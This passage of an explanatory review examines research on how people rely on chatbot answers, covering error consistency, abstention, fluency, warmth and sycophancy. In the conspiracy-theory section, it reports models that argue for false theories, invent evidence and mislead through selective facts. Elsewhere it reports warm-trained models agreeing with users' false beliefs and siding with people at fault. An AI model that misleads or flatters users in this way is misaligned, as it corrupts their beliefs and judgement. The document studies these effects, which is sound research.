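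Other tests give mixed evidence on whether models fail where people do. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that systems answering over 90% of Japanese quiz questions correctly still missed some that most people get right. One answered "torch" where 67% of people knew the answer was "lantern". But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning and found that both tended to struggle with the same questions. When a model makes errors similar to people's, its failures are easier to predict but harder to notice, because a person who holds the same misconception will see nothing wrong with the answer.

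### Does declining more solve the problem?

Not all newer models continue the trend Zhou and colleagues found. In current tests that count declined answers, some leading models decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly, while others guess on more than half of them. How often a model declines now depends largely on how its developer trained it.

How much a user gains when a model declines questions depends on which ones it declines. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 tax questions right if it answered them all. If it declined 20 at random, it would give about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be about 80%. If 14 of the 20 were questions it would have got wrong, it would give 74 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and that accuracy would rise to 92.5%.

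*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) suggests that models can partly predict their own failures. Before each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated how likely they were to succeed. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, so the models could not work through a task before giving an estimate.

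When the chatbot declines to answer some questions, fewer errors reach the translator, but this doesn't help her find the six that remain. It could even make her less likely to look for them, because after seeing the chatbot decline several times, she may assume that the answers it does give are correct.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Even if the translator keeps a list of the questions her chatbot gets wrong, it will help her only if the chatbot gets the same questions wrong next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how consistent models' errors are. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

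Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Two chatbots can both be right 80% of the time on ten yes/no questions but have different error-incoherence. Chatbot A always gets the same two questions wrong, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Chatbot B has a 20% chance of getting each question wrong. If a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer counts as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1, its average error per question is 0.2. Of that, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

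The translator can learn to avoid Chatbot A's two bad questions, but repeating either question will never reveal the mistake. Chatbot B has no specific bad questions to learn, but asking it again helps because a changed answer is a warning, and the majority of five independent answers would be right about 94% of the time. On a benchmark with one attempt per question, both chatbots have the same expected score.

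Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were inconsistent. Question difficulty alone could explain this, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

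The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, the inconsistent share of error stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent". The inconsistent share can also rise while inconsistent errors become less frequent. If a model's error falls from 40% to 20% while the inconsistent share rises from 50% to 80%, its inconsistent errors fall from 20% to 16%.

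Most models made slightly more consistent errors when allowed to reason for longer, and averaging several answers reduced variance as statistical theory predicts. Averaging is less useful when a model takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The study needed tasks with a definite right answer, and it included no users, so it doesn't measure whether people find inconsistent errors harder to anticipate.

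Such failures can matter outside the laboratory. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task and found that several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. Someone who tried one of those models once could have drawn a conclusion consistent with that run and still been badly wrong about the next.

Asking a different chatbot the same question does not always reveal an error. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different developers answered nearly all questions correctly but gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. Their errors clustered in questions that required probability calculations or concerned science that is still changing. A geneticist could learn to be careful with those topics, but a patient who got the same answer from two chatbots would probably think that confirmed it.

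## Do people believe fluent wrong answers as readily as right ones?

Chatbots usually write their wrong answers in the same clear prose as their right ones. People who trust those wrong answers might trust right answers even more, so their trust in wrong answers alone does not show whether accuracy affects them. To find out, researchers have to vary accuracy while keeping the style the same, or vary accuracy and style separately.

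### Eloquent or curt, right or wrong

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested a chatbot that was either eloquent or curt, and that either made false statements or did not. According to the university's research overview, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

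Style may not be the only thing that affects whether people believe an answer. The table uses invented ratings on a seven-point scale to show what we would expect under different explanations.

| If people respond to | Curt, wrong | Curt, right | Eloquent, wrong | Eloquent, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| style only | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| accuracy only | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| both equally | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

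The eloquent, wrong chatbot ties with the curt, right one only in the last row. If style alone mattered, the eloquent one would have won, so the tie suggests that eloquence raised the rating of a wrong chatbot about as much as accuracy raised the rating of a curt one. They would also tie if neither eloquence nor accuracy made any difference, but that is less likely because the university credits fluent language with making the faulty chatbot credible. A small experiment can also show a tie because it cannot detect a modest difference.

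### Medical answers of high and low accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, came closer to varying accuracy alone. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them. Four doctors judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The two groups of answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or readability.

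In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The researchers drew the answers at random from 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 by HealthTap's doctors. The figures are averages on a five-point scale, except in the first row.

| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
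| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |

People rated the high-accuracy answers above the low-accuracy ones on every measure of quality, and were a little more inclined to follow them without looking further. This suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to accuracy, but the evidence is weak. For these ratings, Shekar and colleagues report significant differences only between high-accuracy answers and doctors' answers, on the first three measures. The differences in what people said they would do next could all be due to chance. Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully.

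The "low accuracy" group contained answers to which most of the doctors said "maybe" or worse, so it could include answers that were vague or incomplete rather than wrong. For example, one person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor replied that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed, a cautious reply that a patient would have no obvious reason to doubt.

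The accuracy labels may also have been too harsh. Three of the four doctors who supplied them later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too. They knew which answers came from AI and rated those as much less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other doctors, who did not know the source, found no significant difference between the AI and doctors' answers. If some of the "low-accuracy" answers were good, people were partly right to rate them similarly to the "high-accuracy" ones.

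In another experiment, the researchers told 100 people, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy GPT-3 answers but had no detectable effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. People may have noticed that something was missing from the low-accuracy answers, but finding a significant effect for one set of answers and not the other is weak evidence that the label affected them differently.

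### When the advice is almost always wrong

Ratings don't show whether people would act on an answer or admit that they didn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Language models tend to make up such details because text on the internet rarely mentions them. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time.

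In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask the AI. The next three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined and the percentage they answered correctly.

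| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no bonus | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2, bonus | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3, no bonus | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3, bonus | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4, no bonus | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4, bonus | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without a bonus, people were right about a third as often with AI as without it, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, which asked about confidence after every question, average confidence was 30 on a scale of 0 to 100 for people without AI, who got 28% right, and 76 for people with AI, who got 10% right.

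The bonus helped somewhat. In Study 2, people with a bonus consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice automatically, but the bonus still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, which means that people with a bonus overrode the advice more often. However, they declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

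Under this payment rule, declining a question costs nothing, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, people with AI and a bonus gave 16 right and 76 wrong answers per 100 questions, which would lose them $6.00. People without AI gave 27 right and 32 wrong answers, which would lose them 50 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was so bad. That is true with hindsight, but the participants didn't know it was bad. If chatbots had usually given them right answers before, they had some reason to expect the same here. Participants also received almost no correct advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people follow wrong answers as readily as right ones.

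The results also cannot show how people would fare with a model that is usually right, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge. The same readiness to accept answers could then help people a great deal. If they adopted nine in ten answers from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 81 of 100 questions right from those answers alone, far more than the 28 or so they managed without a model. Saying "I don't know" less often would then mostly be an improvement. The researchers also put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often got the others right.

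Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiments offer more direct evidence on whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones, because the researchers secretly varied the AI's accuracy. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. The experiments did not measure how often people declined to answer.

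### Models told to argue for a conspiracy theory

Most people have no opinion about film trivia. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead studied claims that people already half believed. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model, which the researchers had secretly told to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

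In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these effects were not significantly different, so on average the model was not detectably more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

People also rated the model that argued for the theory more highly than the one that argued against it. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84, and said it gave them more information that was new to them. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 and 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference between the groups is statistically significant but very small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was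 about the same size and not quite significant.

Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model that argued for the theory was also partly agreeing with them, and they described it as more collaborative than the other model. That agreement may explain some of the extra trust. Still, the model's false claims did not reduce people's trust in it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another language model with access to the web checked its claims.

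| GPT-4o version | Belief after arguing for | False claims | Belief after arguing against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the increase in false belief by almost two thirds, while the model remained about as good at arguing against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't promote it. It often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it was only about 64% as effective as the standard model.

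People believed fewer falsehoods after the instruction because the model produced fewer, not because they became better at recognising them. A model's truthfulness therefore matters even to users who cannot detect it. For the same reason, the translator adopted half as many wrong answers from model B as from model A, although she was equally selective with both. A truthfulness score can thus predict how much false information a user accepts without predicting how well she recognises it.

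However, a benchmark that checks the accuracy of each sentence separately can miss some of the harm. In each of the first three experiments, models told to promote a theory still raised belief in it in the quarter of conversations where their claims were most accurate. They could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering.

Models from different developers also differ in how well they resist such instructions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Of these three, Claude raised belief the most with the smallest share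 of false claims (41%). Gemini's share was the largest (89%), and it raised belief the least.

Making a model more persuasive can also make it less truthful. The Decoder reports that in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues of more than 91,000 conversations, the most convincing models were much less accurate than average. In the study, 62% of GPT-4o's statements were accurate when its prompt called for a lot of information, compared with 78% with other prompts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the explanation that a chatbot that has to supply a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

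### Do people mistake easy reading for truth?

One possible reason people accept well-written errors is processing fluency, or how easily the mind takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true. The translator might find a tax threshold more believable in one clear sentence than in a tangled paragraph of official guidance, even if the sentence is wrong. PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* describes the resulting "fluency bias" as a preference for information that is easy to read.

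Trusting fluent writing makes some sense when the writer is a person, since a garbled explanation may well come from someone who doesn't understand the subject. But a language model writes smoothly whether or not it has the facts right. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues more generally that chatbots pose a new challenge for the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources.

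The Radboud experiment fits this explanation best because it varied fluency directly. But eloquent answers might also have seemed more expert or more complete than curt ones, and either impression could have raised their ratings even if ease of reading had no effect.

In the medical study, people said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors', some of which contained typing errors and missing words. They also gave GPT-3 higher average ratings for trustworthiness. But the high-accuracy answers that people trusted most had the worst average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, though the differences were not significant. If ease of reading influenced trust, it was how easy the answers felt to read, which this formula does not measure.

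The other two studies can't isolate the effect of fluency. Marcoccia and colleagues told their model to answer briefly, so people abandoned "I don't know" without a long, polished explanation. But all of the advice was fluent, with no clumsy version for comparison. People may have abandoned "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, or because they felt more comfortable committing to an answer once they had one in front of them. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the models made about 35 claims per conversation, which may not be easy to take in. The researchers think the models persuaded people through the sheer volume of apparent facts, which nobody can check in the middle of a conversation.

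### No effect, or a smaller one?

Accuracy has some effect on how much people trust fluent answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers, slightly false ones and very false ones. People rated the genuine answers most accurate and the very false ones least accurate. Larger errors were therefore easier to notice, a difference that averaging over all wrong answers would hide.

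Costello and colleagues also found two advantages for the truth. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it. When the model argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with each of the four models, and none of the increases was significant. People may have been more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately.

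Whether accuracy matters less than style depends on how bad the errors and the writing are, so neither the Radboud experiment nor the medical study can settle the question in general. In the Radboud experiment, the two seem to have mattered about equally. In the medical study, high-accuracy GPT-3 answers scored 0.20 points higher for trustworthiness than low-accuracy ones, but 0.41 points higher than the doctors' answers. If the doctors were at least as accurate as GPT-3 at its best, something other than accuracy, perhaps clearer writing, had about twice the effect. Warmth also increases agreement with incorrect answers, as Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify*.

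The difference between people's average ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers can also be too small to help them pick out errors. Suppose a chatbot gives the translator 80 good answers and 20 poor ones, and she judges them as people judged GPT-3's medical answers, accepting 95% of the good ones and 87% of the poor ones. She would accept 76 good answers and about 17 poor ones, and reject four good answers and two or three poor ones. About 81% of the answers she accepted would be good, compared with 80% if she had accepted everything.

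## Do warmth and human-like manner raise reliance?

A chatbot can greet its user, praise her question and add an emoji, and developers choose much of this manner deliberately. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that companies such as Replika design theirs for friendship and romance. A friendly greeting doesn't indicate whether the answer after it is right, so if it makes the translator rely on her chatbot more, she will probably adopt more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

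### Greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of greetings with a game. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They either relied on the agent's unseen answer or said they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. The opening words were phrases that nine language models often produce. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

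In the first experiment, everyone played with two agents that used the same phrases, but one began half of its replies with a greeting. The table shows how much higher, in percent, the greeting agent's results were than the other agent's.

| Greeting | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Perceived human-likeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | 49.2 | 7.3 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
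| "Thank you for the question!" | 33.8 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | 44.8 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| "I'm here to help." | 25.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| "I can assist you with that." | 12.7 | 4.8 | −8.0 | 1.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

The greetings made the agent seem a third warmer, but players' reliance on it rose by less than two percentage points. The last greeting made the agent seem less human-like, yet reliance rose by the average amount.

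The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. Zhou and colleagues got this figure by grouping players by how competent they found the greeting agent compared with the other one, then comparing reliance between the groups, so it doesn't measure the effect of greetings. The correlation between perceived competence and reliance was 0.96, but it seems to be based on group averages, which hide most of the variation between individuals. The players also gave their ratings after the game, so someone who had just relied on an agent many times might well have called it competent for that reason.

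The second experiment varied how confident the agents usually sounded. One agent mixed moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", with phrases of certainty, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time with the confident agent and 57% with the doubtful one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) A moderate phrase probably seems more reassuring from an agent that is usually unsure. Players still rated the doubtful agent less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

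The third experiment varied the subject matter. Players relied on moderately confident replies about 59% of the time in mathematics and algebra, and about 51% in philosophy, religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think computers are good at calculation. Players may also have felt less able to solve algebra problems themselves.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of the wording. In the second experiment, players relied on phrases expressing certainty 95% of the time and on phrases expressing doubt 10% of the time.

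The smallest differences may also be due to chance. For the five-point gap in the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues report a t-test with 1,998 degrees of freedom, although only 50 people took part. They appear to have resampled the data 1,000 times for each agent and treated every resampled average as a new observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. Their result implies that the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline. If the greeting experiment was similarly noisy, its 1.7% increase is no evidence that greetings affect reliance.

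The game also differs from ordinary use. Players never saw an answer, so they could not notice when one was wrong, and the experiment cannot measure appropriate reliance. They had little to go on except the opening words, so a greeting probably influenced them more than it would next to a full answer. They also knew that their pay did not depend on their score.

### Conversational answers about health

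A larger experiment did give people complete answers, which were false. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

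People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A conversational style seems to keep people from applying this assumption.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer:

- one group had no way to check it;
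- one saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- one had to click a verification button before continuing;
- one could click the button or ignore it.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Those people may already have been more doubtful, so the version that required a click is a better test of whether checking itself lowers trust. But every answer was false, so any drop in trust looked like an improvement, even if the button would have made people doubt true answers just as much.

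The university's account gives no effect sizes, so the influence of conversational style could be large or small. With two styles and four verification conditions, each combination had only about 60 people. The main outcome was how credible participants rated the answer to a question they had picked from a list. Conversational style might have less influence on people with a real illness.

### Who accepts a warm chatbot's mistakes?

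Yazan and colleagues observed 199 people answering six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions each person saw were wrong. The chatbot had a neutral version and a warm one, which used the neutral text rewritten with an enthusiastic opening ("Amazing question!"), emotional words, emojis and an offer to continue the conversation. People could question the chatbot further or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

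Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement (0.72 on the logistic scale, p = 0.030). At that rate, someone who would accept 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 58% of the warm one's. The margin of error is wide, from an 8% increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase.

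Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same, at 0.66, and just missed significance (p = 0.057). This suggests that warmth made people more agreeable whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The effect across all questions was also not significant (p = 0.077).

Warmth had no detectable effect on how accurate people were or on whether they checked. It can raise agreement with wrong answers without lowering accuracy because each question had four options, and someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. The two styles also differed fairly mildly. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the neutral one rather friendly.

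Several characteristics of the users mattered at least as much as the chatbot's style:

- **Trust in chatbots.** People who trusted chatbots more by one standard deviation were more likely to accept wrong answers, by about as much as the warm style achieved (0.71). They were also more likely to accept right answers, and much less likely to open ordinary websites.
- **Doubts about the question.** People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot accepted far fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.
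- **Familiarity with the topic.** People who felt they knew the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, because they were more inclined to agree with it.
- **Chatbot literacy.** People who knew more about AI terms and tools were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often.

Only the last of these helped people respond to wrong answers without detectably worsening their response to right ones, and it is the only one that resembles selective reliance. The others mostly moved people towards accepting or doubting everything.

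These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. The researchers asked about trust at the end, after people had seen the chatbot's answers, and about difficulty after each question. A person who had just found a website contradicting the chatbot would have had good reason to say the question was hard for it.

Whether people checked answers was largely a matter of habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. They were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, so they seem to have found no clues in the answers about which ones to check. Opening more websites was not associated with better results either, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools did better, regardless of whether they used those tools more than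 usual on a given question. This may be because the kind of people who consult a second chatbot do better anyway.

Participants had to install the tracking extension, and most people who started the survey left at that point. Those who stayed may be unusually relaxed about technology.

### Does a warm persona make the model less accurate?

In both of those experiments, the researchers decided which answers were wrong. In ordinary use, training a model to be friendlier may also change how often it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on real conversations whose chatbot replies they had rewritten. The new replies expressed more empathy and validated the user's feelings, but were meant to keep the same content.

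The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

The average increase in error rate was 7.4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but those are not typical of plain questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an extra 7 points could more than double a low error rate or raise a high one by a fifth.

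Warm models fell further behind the original models when a message expressed sadness, with the gap growing to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the message included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. It shrank to about 5 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Fine-tuning can harm a model in other ways, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions their error rate was up to 13 points lower. Shorter answers explained little of the difference either, so warmth itself seems to be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing often occurs alongside white lies and a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns to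 sound warm may also pick up those habits.

Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the largest increases from such instructions were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues' experiment also used instructions, but it fixed the first answers in advance, so it could measure only how warmth affects the user.

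Only some model-side scores would reveal the problem. On MMLU, the benchmark behind *ChatBench*, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would conclude that the friendlier manner had done no harm. TruthfulQA would have shown a clear drop, even though its scores usually track capability across models. But its standard questions don't come from sad or mistaken users, so it would still have understated the harm in conversations with those users, where warmth did the most damage.

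The five models are old by current standards, and the study involved no users. The researchers also trained for warmth alone, whereas a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. The results show that warmth can lower accuracy, but not that it does so in every friendly chatbot.

### Friendly tone or agreement?

Users may like a model that tells them they are right more than one that only sounds kind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated agreement from a kind tone. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

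The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that gave either supportive or critical replies. The table compares the supportive replies with the critical ones, and a dash marks results the paper gives only in other units.

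| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +6% | – | +8% |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +13% | – | +13% |

Agreement thus changed people's judgement of the dispute considerably more than their trust in the adviser. It also affected their letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the letters.

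A warm, human-like tone had almost no effect in the first experiment, where half of the replies had that tone and the other half sounded neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly change how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. The only significant difference was that supportive replies raised people's belief in the adviser's moral integrity less when the tone was warm.

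In the second experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a person had written them and told others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the advice lower, but the advice influenced them just as much. If a developer added an "AI-generated" label to make people more careful, trust would fall, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the label had worked.

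Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a supportive model with a disapproving one and did not include a neutral adviser. The 6 to 8% difference in trust could therefore mean that flattery raises trust, that criticism lowers it, or both. The critical model was also not necessarily more accurate in the live chats, since it disapproved of people's behaviour regardless of what they had done. Only the imagined disputes, which the forum had already judged, come close to comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

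The preference for agreement lasts beyond a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. If that is the reason, better advice from a less flattering model may not change their preference. Two of the researchers also led the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so the finding is less independent than a replication by another group.

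### When the score falls and reliance rises

Warmth could therefore push accuracy and reliance in opposite directions. The earlier example of the translator and model B can give an estimate of how much this would matter. Model B is right on 80 of the 100 yes/no questions on which they disagree, and she adopts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose a warm manner doubles the odds of her accepting any answer, roughly as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, and warmth training makes the model wrong in 7 more of the 100 cases.

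| | Neutral | Warm, equally accurate | Warm, less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers adopted | 64 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 65 of 73 |
| Wrong answers adopted | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 15 of 27 |

If only the model's manner changes, she adopts three more wrong answers but seven more right ones, so she benefits on balance unless the errors are much more serious. If the model also becomes less accurate, she adopts nearly twice as many wrong answers as before and hardly any more right ones. Her joint accuracy stays at about 76% because she rejects fewer right answers.

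The example combines results from separate experiments with different models, and its most important assumption, that warmth doubles the odds of acceptance, is the least certain. *REL-A.I.* found almost no effect of greetings on behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues found that tone did not change people's judgements. Yazan and colleagues also cite mixed earlier results. Xiao and colleagues found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept chatbots, but Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

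The evidence that agreement raises trust is more consistent. Cheng and colleagues found this effect in all three of their experiments, and Costello and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction when a model argued for theories that people already half believed. Warmth training reduced accuracy in all five models tested, but only one team has reported this, in two papers that describe the same experiments. To test whether warmth training leads people to adopt more wrong answers, a study would need to give people either a model trained to be warm or its original version, let both make their own mistakes, and record which answers people adopt.

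## Does telling people a model's accuracy or confidence help?

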